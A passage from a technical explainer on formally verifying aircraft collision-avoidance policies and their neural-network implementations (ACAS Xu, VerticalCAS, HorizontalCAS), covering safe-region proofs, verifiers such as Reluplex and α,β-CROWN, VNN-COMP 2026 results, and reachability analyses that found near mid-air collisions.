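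In the game with vertical manoeuvres, the ownship chooses its acceleration first. The intruder can then change its acceleration as often as it likes before the ownship chooses again. This order deliberately disadvantages the ownship, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. If the intruder can accelerate at up to *c*, the ownship wins by accelerating at *a* + *c* instead of *a*. The intruder can cancel at most *c* of that acceleration, so the vertical separation grows at least as fast as it would against a passive intruder. The original safe region therefore still applies, provided *v* and *V* measure the climb rate relative to the intruder.

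The guarantee requires strong acceleration from the ownship. If *c* is an eighth of g, the pilot has to accelerate at three-eighths of g, although the ACAS X design assumes only a quarter of g for a first advisory. In the proof's strategy, the ownship keeps accelerating at *c* after the relative climb rate reaches its target, in case the intruder does the same. Over 20 seconds this would add about 4,800 feet per minute to the ownship's climb rate, more than three times the rate in an ordinary climb advisory. Later models in the paper limit the relative climb rate and let the ownship adjust as it reaches a limit.

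In another game, the intruder can change the closing speed, for example by turning. An advisory is then safe only if it works at every closing speed from zero to a stated maximum. The intruder can't turn round and chase the ownship. Without some such limit, little could be proved, because, as Cleaveland and colleagues note, no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

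### Testing neural networks against the regions

The regions are also useful for checking networks. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) applies them to VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source policy loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa. The policy has nine networks, one for each previous advisory.

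The networks take the time until the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally as an input, but not the distance or the closing speed. That time doesn't determine how long the aircraft will stay within range, which could be a few seconds or several minutes. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft stay within range once they reach it. They also had to replace the curved boundaries of the safeable regions with straight segments, because their network verifier, Reluplex, handles only linear conditions. They placed the segments so that the area to check became larger.

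This produced 42,032 queries, each used to check whether a network ever issues a particular unsafeable advisory in a small region where a safeable one exists. Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of them (9.4%). In about two-thirds of these, the network gave "clear of conflict". In one, the aircraft were close in both altitude and time, and the network should clearly have issued an advisory.

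Other counterexamples are weaker evidence of danger. In some places, the area where only a climb is safeable meets the area where only a descent is safeable at a single point. To pass, the network would have to switch advisories exactly at that point, but it only approximates the table, so its boundary will almost always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues suggest checking only situations in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network some room to switch. Using finer straight segments didn't reduce the number of counterexamples, which was the same at every level of detail in a separate set of 143,048 queries.

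### From a safe region to a proof about a network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, connect the two kinds of proof formally. They start from a theorem like Jeannin and colleagues' and extract two conditions from it. One is an invariant, which describes the states that the theorem covers. The other gives the advisories *B*(*s*) that the theorem permits in state *s*. The network π then has to satisfy

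$$\text{for every state } s:\quad \text{invariant}(s)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(s)\in B(s)$$

This rule is situational, meaning that the permitted advisories depend on the state. It concerns one decision at a time, so a network verifier can check it without simulating motion. The theorem about motion already proves that a policy obeying the rule never causes an NMAC, over any length of time. An open-loop check of this rule therefore gives a closed-loop guarantee, whereas checking a rule written from intuition does not.

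The conditions contain squares and products, which most network verifiers can't handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate them with straight segments, run an ordinary verifier, and then test each apparent counterexample against the exact conditions. For one VerticalCAS network, this last step ruled out every counterexample that the approximation had produced.

The method was applied to eight VerticalCAS networks, for level-flying intruders 6 to 40 seconds away. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, each in under half an hour. The other six failed, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one case, after an advisory to climb, the network reversed to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later. When the intruder was itself climbing or descending, a less complete search found counterexamples for the two networks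 that had passed, too.

The two passes are also limited because the check ignored "clear of conflict", the advisory that accounted for most of the failures in 2019. A network that passed might still fail to advise a maneuver when one is needed. However, the theorem behind the check requires each advisory to be safe for the whole encounter, so some of the failures may be cases that a later advisory would correct.

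### Reusing a proof when the design changes

A small change to a model can require redoing much of its proof. Jeannin and colleagues needed over 200 tactics, the instructions that guide KeYmaera X through a proof, just to replace the "for every *t*" version of the region with the equivalent inequalities. The two versions are equivalent only if certain quantities, such as the closing speed, aren't negative, so the prover's ordinary substitution rule didn't apply.

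In *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, Prebet and Platzer (2026) make such a substitution by proving only that the necessary conditions hold where the change occurs. KeYmaera X then transfers the rest of the proof automatically. This reduced the ACAS X proof to 16 tactics.

The technique can also make an idealised controller more realistic. Some of the hybrid-game proofs assume that the ownship can react at the exact moment it reaches a limit, but real software runs at fixed intervals. Prebet and Platzer transfer a proof from the first kind of controller to the second, using the example of a car that must stop before a given point. At 20 metres per second, braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and its controller runs ten times a second, it may accelerate only while it is at least 42.8 metres from the point.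 Prebet and Platzer haven't yet applied this step to the aircraft games.

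## Can a neural network be proved to obey a rule for every input?

Teuber and colleagues turn the requirement that a whole encounter be safe into a rule about individual decisions. A network verifier then has to check that the network obeys this rule in every state.

Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a network obeys a rule for every input. A grid with 100 values for each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network has ten billion points, but neighbouring points differ by about 600 feet in distance and 3.6 degrees in each angle, and the network could break the rule somewhere between them. A proof covers the inputs between the points by analysing the network's formula instead of its outputs at chosen points.

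### Why a proof has to search over cases

Each hidden unit in these networks takes a weighted sum *z* of the values in the layer before it, plus a constant, and applies a function called a rectified linear unit (ReLU):

$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

If *z* is positive, the unit is active and outputs *z*. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Given a list of the active units, a verifier could replace each active unit with its *z* and each inactive one with 0. The network would then be a linear formula, and linear programming could check the rule quickly.

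Units switch on and off as the inputs change. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly for every network. A practical verifier has to skip almost all of the combinations.

General-purpose solvers do this badly. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple questions about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and the fifth answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one question.

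### How Reluplex repairs a guess

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities. It starts with a guess that breaks some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input *x*, two hidden units and one output *y*:

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

The output is therefore the absolute value of *x*. Suppose the rule is that *y* must stay below 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. To look for a counterexample, Reluplex keeps the condition and reverses the requirement, so it needs 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1 and 0.5 ≤ *y* ≤ 1. (The upper limit on *y* excludes nothing here.)

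Each hidden unit gets two variables, *p* for its value before the ReLU and *q* for its value after. The network then becomes five constraints:

$$p_1=x,\quad p_2=-x,\quad y=q_1+q_2,\quad q_1=\max(0,p_1),\quad q_2=\max(0,p_2)$$

Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. Each repair may break another constraint, which it repairs next:

| Repair | *x* | *p*₁ | *q*₁ | *p*₂ | *q*₂ | *y* | Still broken |
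|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | *y* is below 0.5 |
| Raise *y* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *y* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ |
| Raise *q*₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *q*₁ = max(0, *p*₁) |
| Raise *p*₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *p*₁ = *x* |
| Raise *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | *p*₂ = −*x* |
| Lower *p*₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The last row satisfies every constraint, so *x* = 0.5 is a counterexample. Reluplex found it without trying the different combinations of active and inactive units.

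Now change the condition to −0.4 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.4. The rule is true for these inputs, so no series of repairs can succeed. If Reluplex has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases. Suppose it splits on the first unit:

- If the unit is active, *x* is at least 0. The second unit then outputs 0, and *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.4.
- If the unit is inactive, *x* is at most 0. The first unit then outputs 0, and *y* = −*x*, which is again at most 0.4.

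Neither case can reach 0.5, so the rule holds. Splitting on the first unit also determined the state of the second. Katz and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale in the ACAS Xu networks, where after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the units, the limits it derived for the others often determined all of their states.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Reluplex searches for values that would break the rule. Today's leading tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits that the output cannot exceed. It combines bound propagation, which carries limits forward or backward through the layers, with branch and bound, which splits the problem when the limits are too loose. It won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

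A constructed network with two hidden units is enough to show both steps:

$$y=\max(0,x)-\max(0,2x-1),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

The rule is that *y* must stay below 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 0.5, but the verifier doesn't know that.

The crudest method finds a separate range for each unit. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives *y* an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too high because it combines the first unit's largest value, which occurs at *x* = 1, with the second unit's smallest, which occurs only when *x* is 0.5 or less.

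Straight lines keep track of how both units depend on *x*. Over this range, the first unit never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. The second never falls below α(2*x* − 1), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Together these give

$$y\le \frac{x+1}{2}-\alpha(2x-1)$$

The verifier can choose the slope that gives the lowest limit. With α = 0.25 the terms in *x* cancel and the limit is 0.75. That is better than 1 but still above 0.6, so the verifier splits on the first unit:

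| Case | First unit | Best limit on *y* |
|---|---|---|
| *x* ≤ 0 | Outputs 0 | 0 |
| *x* ≥ 0 | Outputs *x* | 0.5, with α = 0.5 |

Both limits are below 0.6, so the rule holds for every *x* in the range. If the limit for one case had still been above 0.6, the verifier would have split that case again. Once it has split on every unit, each case is linear and the answer is exact, apart from rounding. In the tool's name, α refers to the adjustable slopes and β to how it includes each split's conditions in the limits.

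These calculations run well on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. If the network has only a few inputs, a verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the units, as the tool PyRAT can for small networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a further improvement to α,β-CROWN that removes the parts of a case already known to contain no counterexample. This cut the total running time by more than half on one set of control problems.

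### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues call their ten rules for the ACAS Xu networks "properties". They tested some on many of the 45 networks and others on only one:

| Property | Condition | Requirement | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score of "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" doesn't have the worst score | Proved for 1, broken by 35 |
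| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 tested |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 tested |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out on 1 |
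| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Broken by 1 |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 |

Each phrase in the table stands for a box of input values. In full, property 3 is

$$\left.\begin{aligned}1500\le\rho&\le1800\\-0.06\le\theta&\le0.06\\\psi&\ge3.10\\v_{\text{own}}&\ge980\\v_{\text{int}}&\ge960\end{aligned}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the advisory is not "clear of conflict"}$$

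The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its heading is nearly opposite to the ownship's.

The proofs were slow. Property 4 took about five minutes per network on average, but property 6 took 50 hours for its one network. Reluplex needed about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 for 41 networks. Those splits were still a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of unit states, and Reluplex never had to split on half or more of the 300 units at once.

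Katz and colleagues also tested a different kind of rule, that small changes to an input don't change the advisory. They chose five inputs to one network and let every value vary by up to δ. With δ at 0.1, the rule held for three of the inputs. For the other two, it held only when δ was 0.025 or less. Such a rule protects against sensor noise but doesn't require the advisory to be right, so a network that always advised "strong left" would pass.

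### A flawed rule, a timeout and a flawed network

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst of the five scores when an intruder is more than ten miles away and far slower than the ownship. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 broke this rule, though Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. All 36 networks are for situations where the previous advisory was a turn, and they are strongly biased toward repeating that advisory, which the rule's condition did not take into account.

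This explanation is only partly convincing. A preference for repeating "weak left" would explain why "weak left" scores better than "clear of conflict", but a network breaks property 2 only if all four turns score better, including the turns to the right. The scores may be so close together at such distances that small errors decide their order. In any case, the failure is evidence that the rule didn't express what was intended. It isn't evidence of danger, because an unnecessary turn ten miles from another aircraft is mainly a nuisance. A better rule would state the acceptable advisories for each previous advisory.

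The check of Property 7 timed out, so it doesn't show whether the network obeys the rule. The rule's condition covers almost every input the network can receive: any distance up to 60,760 feet, any direction and heading, and all the usual speeds. The only restriction is that the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. A larger range of inputs contains more combinations of active and inactive units, so broad rules are usually harder to prove than narrow ones.

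Property 8 requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the intruder is behind the ownship and to its right, flying in roughly the same direction, and the previous advisory was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input that violated this property. The lookup table gave different advice for that input, so the network had copied the table incorrectly. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

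### The same properties in 2026

VNN-COMP still uses the original networks and properties. It tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those that Katz and colleagues left out, and the other six on one network each. This makes 186 instances, each pairing one network with one property. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance, to keep the total under six hours. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one.

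| Tool | Rules proved | Counterexamples found | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 |
| Act | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 |
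| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 |

Three tools solved every instance. Developers at Stony Brook University built one of them, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, solved half of the instances. The benchmark is now too easy for comparing the best tools, but it is still useful for finding mistakes in the others.

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the properties, but the totals and the pattern of results fit the order in which Katz and colleagues listed the properties. If the order is the same, PyRAT proved property 1 for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, including the four on which Reluplex had timed out. In that case, α,β-CROWN also showed that properties 7 and 8 are false, finding counterexamples in 0.37 and 0.32 seconds.

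On the same assumption, the results divide as follows:

| Property | Proved | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 42 | 3 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 4 | 0 |

The six failures of properties 3 and 4 come from the networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded. These networks apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds. Aircraft less than 1,800 feet apart and closing this fast will have passed each other long before then, so "clear of conflict" is probably the right advice, even though it breaks the rule. The networks used after a turn advisory obey the rule even with 100 seconds left, so they keep advising a turn that the aircraft may not need.

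Property 2 is more troubling because five of its 39 failures are in networks whose previous advisory was "clear of conflict". A preference for repeating the previous advisory would favour "clear of conflict", so it can't explain these five. The 2026 results also differ slightly from those of 2017. Of the 36 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, 35 broke property 2 in the 2017 results and 34 in the 2026 results. At least five tools proved the rule for each of the remaining two. Ladner and colleagues don't discuss the difference. It may come from rounding, which can affect both proofs and counterexamples.

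### Rounding and the test for a counterexample

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Even the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1.

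Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can change which score is lowest, and therefore the advisory, when two scores are almost equal. A network that obeys a rule in exact arithmetic might break it on a particular computer, or the reverse. One precaution is to prove a stricter rule, in which the permitted advisory must have the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error.

The verifier's arithmetic is a separate source of error. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would make it at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error after every 5,000 rearrangements of its equations and rebuilds them from the originals if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for rounding correctly on ordinary processors,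 but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors. Kaulen and colleagues record that PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025. In 2026 it ran on a machine with one.

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that fell outside the rule's limits by no more than a small tolerance. This effectively changed the rule being checked. If a rule applied up to 1,800 feet, for example, one tool could find a bad advisory at 1,800.00001 feet while another correctly proved the original rule, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

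In 2026 the input had to meet the rule's condition exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software, and sorted the results into three groups:

| Output on the reference software | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rule exactly | Full points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points |
| Breaks the rule only if allowed a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for a tool that claimed a proof |
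| Doesn't break the rule even with the tolerance | Penalty |

This stops a near miss from discrediting a correct proof. The underlying problem remains because the reference software also rounds its results, and another version might give a different answer in a borderline case. An aircraft manufacturer would need to run the test with the software and processor that the aircraft will use.

### Checking the verifiers

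A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. It is much harder to check a verifier's claim that none exists, because that claim depends on the verifier having no bugs. A verifier is unsound if it can report a rule as proved when the network violates it.

SobolBox is unsound by design. It samples the inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a rule as proved if it finds no violation. On ACAS Xu it reported a rule as proved 115 times without a penalty, so a good sampling method can be right very often. On another benchmark, with image-generating networks, it received penalties for two answers.

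The competition includes two benchmarks intended to catch verifiers' errors. For SAT ReLU, the organisers convert 100 logic problems with known answers into networks, half of which have a counterexample. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them, so an unsound verifier may wrongly claim a proof. SuperSimple had 14 penalised answers on SAT ReLU, and NeuralSAT had eight on SoundnessBench. Even α,β-CROWN had one on SoundnessBench, its only penalised answer in the main competition.

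Some penalties are for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate had 955 penalised answers across all benchmarks, largely because a late bug corrupted the counterexamples it had found. Still, the record of penalties is a good reason not to rely on a single tool. Agreement among all three tools with complete ACAS Xu results is stronger evidence, although they share some techniques and could share a mistake. Ladner and colleagues suggest a better long-term goal of requiring each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The KeYmaera X proofs about safe regions already have this protection.

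### What a proved property says about collisions

Even a correct proof shows only that the network obeys the rule as written. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than 1,500, but the network issues the advisory with the lowest score. A network that satisfies Property 1 could therefore still issue a different advisory, even for an intruder ten miles away.

Property 3 does constrain the advisory, but too late to help. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Suppose the ownship begins a strong turn immediately, at 3 degrees (0.052 radians) per second. At 980 feet per second, the turn moves it sideways by only about

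$$\tfrac12\times 980\times 0.052\times 0.93^2\approx 22\ \text{ft}$$

If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will come within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises. All 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested obey the rule, but none could prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC) from inside the box. Preventing one depends on the advice given earlier, at distances outside the box.

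Property 4 leaves more time because the ownship is overtaking the intruder. If neither aircraft turns, they come within 500 feet of each other in 2 to 6.5 seconds, so a turn might still keep them apart. But a turn in either direction satisfies the property, and the proof does not cover the network's later outputs or the aircraft's motion.

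## Does a policy that obeys its rules avoid every collision?

No, a policy can issue a sensible advisory every second and still bring about an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer found this in VerticalCAS, the simplified policy based on ACAS Xa, when they assumed that the pilot takes three seconds to respond. If an intruder is just above the ownship, the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, and the ownship rises past the intruder. The intruder is now below, so the network advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. Every advisory points away from the intruder when the network issues it, yet the aircraft stay close together.

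A policy can obey rules about single decisions and still end up in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Checking the whole encounter can catch this, working either forwards from every way an encounter might begin or backwards from every NMAC.

### Forwards from the start of the encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the possible situations into small boxes, or cells. For each cell, a network verifier called ReluVal finds every advisory the network could issue within it. They then calculate where the aircraft could be one second later under each advisory, and mark as reachable every cell that overlaps the result. Repeating this for each second gives all the cells an encounter could pass through.

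For example, take a cell in which a level-flying intruder is 200 to 210 feet above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second. Suppose the network could issue either "descend" or "clear of conflict" somewhere in this cell. In the basic version of the analysis, "descend" means accelerating downward at 12.2 feet per second squared, and "clear of conflict" allows up to 3 in either direction. One second later, the possibilities are:

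| Advisory | Intruder's height above the ownship | Ownship's vertical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Descend | 204.1 to 216.1 ft | −12.2 to −10.2 ft per second |
| Clear of conflict | 196.5 to 211.5 ft | −3 to 5 ft per second |

The method assumes that either advisory could come from any point in the cell, even if the network issues "clear of conflict" only in one corner. It also marks a whole cell as reachable if the resulting states overlap any part of it. Both simplifications can only make the reachable set too large, so if no NMAC cell is reachable, the policy can't cause an NMAC under the assumed motion. A reachable NMAC cell may indicate a real danger, or it may come from the simplifications.

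### What the forward method proved

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, the version that advises turns, avoid every NMAC under these conditions:

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Level flight | Straight flight at 185 ft per second |
| Ownship speed | Not an input | 200 ft per second |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions for ReluVal | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
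| Computing time for those questions | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Smallest separation when the aircraft come within range in the other dimension | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |

The analysis can't stop when the aircraft come within range of each other, because they might then keep flying together. Julian and Kochenderfer continued until the reachable set stopped changing, which took another 29 seconds of simulated flight for VerticalCAS and 115 for HorizontalCAS. The set would stay the same at every later second, so the proofs cover encounters of any length.

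The VerticalCAS proof still holds if each of the pilot's accelerations can differ from its assumed value by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the smallest separation falls to 101 feet. For climb and descend advisories, this range is wider than the one used to compute the policy. The proof fails at 6 feet per second squared. It also fails with the three-second delay, unless the system is limited to reversing its advisory once.

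The HorizontalCAS proof is much more fragile. It requires both aircraft to follow their assumed turn rates exactly, and even slightly looser limits make an NMAC reachable. For networks trained with a lower penalty for alerts, the proof held with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but those networks also issued more alerts. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the proof failed because the networks could issue both "strong left" and "strong right" in many cells. It also failed when the two aircraft had equal speeds, because the simplifications let the intruder get closer than it really could.

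### Bad advice in situations that never arise

The VerticalCAS proof seems to contradict two results from earlier sections. Julian and colleagues found thousands of unsafe advisories in VerticalCAS networks, and Teuber and colleagues found that six of eight networks failed even against intruders in level flight.

Those checks covered every situation in which a safe advisory existed, whether or not the policy would bring the aircraft there. In one of Teuber and colleagues' counterexamples, the network has already advised a climb and then reverses to a strong descent. If the network would never have advised that climb seconds earlier, the counterexample can't occur in flight. Forward reachability leaves out situations that the policy can't lead to. This omission probably explains part of the difference, but the comparison isn't exact because the studies used different networks and different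 assumptions about the pilot.

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues measured the same effect in a small network trained by reinforcement learning to avoid an intruder that was trying to hit it. They identified 185,000 critical cells, in which the right action would keep the ownship safe and a wrong one might not. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of these, and over 90% of the others contained a counterexample. Yet only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters ever entered a critical cell, so the network's good record depends mostly on staying out of those cells and much less on what it does inside them.

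### Backwards from every NMAC

HorizontalCAS has smaller networks than the public ACAS Xu prototype, and its proof covers a single pair of speeds. Bak and Tran tried to prove the prototype safe at every speed its designers trained it for, from 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and from 0 to 1,200 for the intruder.

They began by rounding the state before it reaches the networks, which they call quantisation. With 500-foot steps, for example, the networks receive 1,750 feet for any distance east between 1,500 and 2,000 feet. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so running the networks on every input replaces the verifier.

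Next, they divided all possible NMACs into groups. The first attempt used 500-foot steps for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. This gave 4 groups of positions, 11 of ownship speeds, 12 of intruder speeds and 240 of headings. Each combination also needed one of five last advisories, and the aircraft could be either at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically:

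$$4\times 11\times 12\times 240\times 5\times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200$$

From each group, the program works backwards one second at a time. If the last advisory was "strong right", it undoes one second of a strong right turn to find where the aircraft must have been. It then runs the networks on the rounded states in that region and keeps only those where a network would have issued "strong right", since the rest could not have led to this NMAC. The program repeats the step until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, a distance at which the system is not yet active.

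If every group runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If one leads back to the start of an encounter, the program replays that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay also ends in an NMAC, the original system is unsafe. Otherwise the program makes the rounding finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that a rounded system is safe or finds a failure of the original system.

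Working backwards suits this problem because the NMAC zone is tiny compared with the space in which an encounter can begin. It also undoes each turn exactly, which avoids the errors that accumulate in the forward method. With HorizontalCAS's two fixed speeds, the method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 61 seconds on a 128-processor server, or about two CPU-hours at most.

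### The collisions it found

With the full range of speeds, the program usually needed less than a minute of computing time to find an NMAC that the original networks also failed to prevent. It did so even with perfect sensors, instant responses and a straight-flying intruder. Bak and Tran describe four of the failures in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft per second) | Intruder speed (ft per second) | What happened |
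|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the ownship was too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The system turned the ownship into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship kept turning right for a few seconds too long |
| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" about 17 seconds before the NMAC |

The second failure is the most troubling. The intruder approached from behind on the left. If both aircraft had kept their starting headings and speeds, it would have crossed behind the ownship and passed about 4,260 feet away. The system advised a weak right turn when the aircraft were still 54,540 feet apart. It kept advising right turns for the next 54 seconds, which turned the ownship almost 90 degrees. The aircraft ended up 254 feet apart.

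In the fourth failure, the switch came as the intruder passed directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values mean the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of a network's input range, so the network has to learn separately that they call for the same advice. Bak and Tran think this jump is the likely cause.

The third failure is a narrow one. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just inside the 500-foot limit.

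Most of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved in 32 minutes that the system was safe in all 3.7 million cases. The proof is impressive but not very useful, because those speeds are about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners cruise. The system was unsafe just below that range, at 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

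The proof also applies only to the rounded system, not the original networks. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft, though this would probably make the advice slightly worse. A smaller gap is that the analysis checks for an NMAC only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an aircraft crosses the 1,000-foot-wide zone in half a second, so it could pass through between checks. Bak and Tran say that a standard enlargement of the sets would cover the time in between.

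### How often random simulation finds the failures

Bak and Tran also ran 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions, and repeated this 100 times:

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Aircraft converging vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average NMACs per 1.5 million encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Roughly one in | 88,000 | 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated NMAC | 452 ft per second | 343 ft per second |
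| Fastest ownship in an NMAC found by working backwards | 882 ft per second | 964 ft per second |

When aircraft converge vertically, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is harder to find by chance, because they have to reach the same altitude just as they come close horizontally.

In the simulated failures at equal altitude, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (Bak and Tran's text reverses these, describing slow intruders and fast ownships.) None of these 150 million encounters produced an NMAC with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. An engineer relying on the simulations might have concluded that only very fast intruders were dangerous, and would have missed the failure with an intruder at 390 feet per second.

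These frequencies aren't estimates of risk in real airspace. The simulations drew every speed and direction with equal probability, but real traffic mostly follows a few typical patterns.

### Ten encounters that the same networks pass

The same prototype has also passed closed-loop tests. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proposed ten benchmark encounters in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. In each, the two aircraft are on a collision course at the same altitude, with fixed speeds and headings, but the ownship may start anywhere in a rectangle 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long. Two forward-reachability tools, NNV and nnenum, proved that the ownship stays safe in all ten. On average, nnenum took about three minutes per encounter and NNV took 39 hours.

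This is consistent with Bak and Tran's findings, because none of the ten encounters resembles their failures at low ownship speed. The intruder is at most three times as fast as the ownship in the benchmark, but eight to ten times as fast in the first two failures and 3.5 times in the fourth. The benchmark also updates the advisory every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that their encounters aren't meant to cover every situation. Passing all ten shows that a policy is safe near those encounters, but not across the much larger range of possible ones.

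*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) combines nnenum with Verse, a program that tracks how several vehicles move. Verse can use simulations to estimate how much a small change in a vehicle's starting position alters its path. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, so it is weaker than a proof.

### Was the prototype tested outside its intended use?

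Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, not the standard ACAS Xu or the table that the prototype's networks imitate. One might also object that they made the prototype fail by putting it in situations it was never meant to handle.

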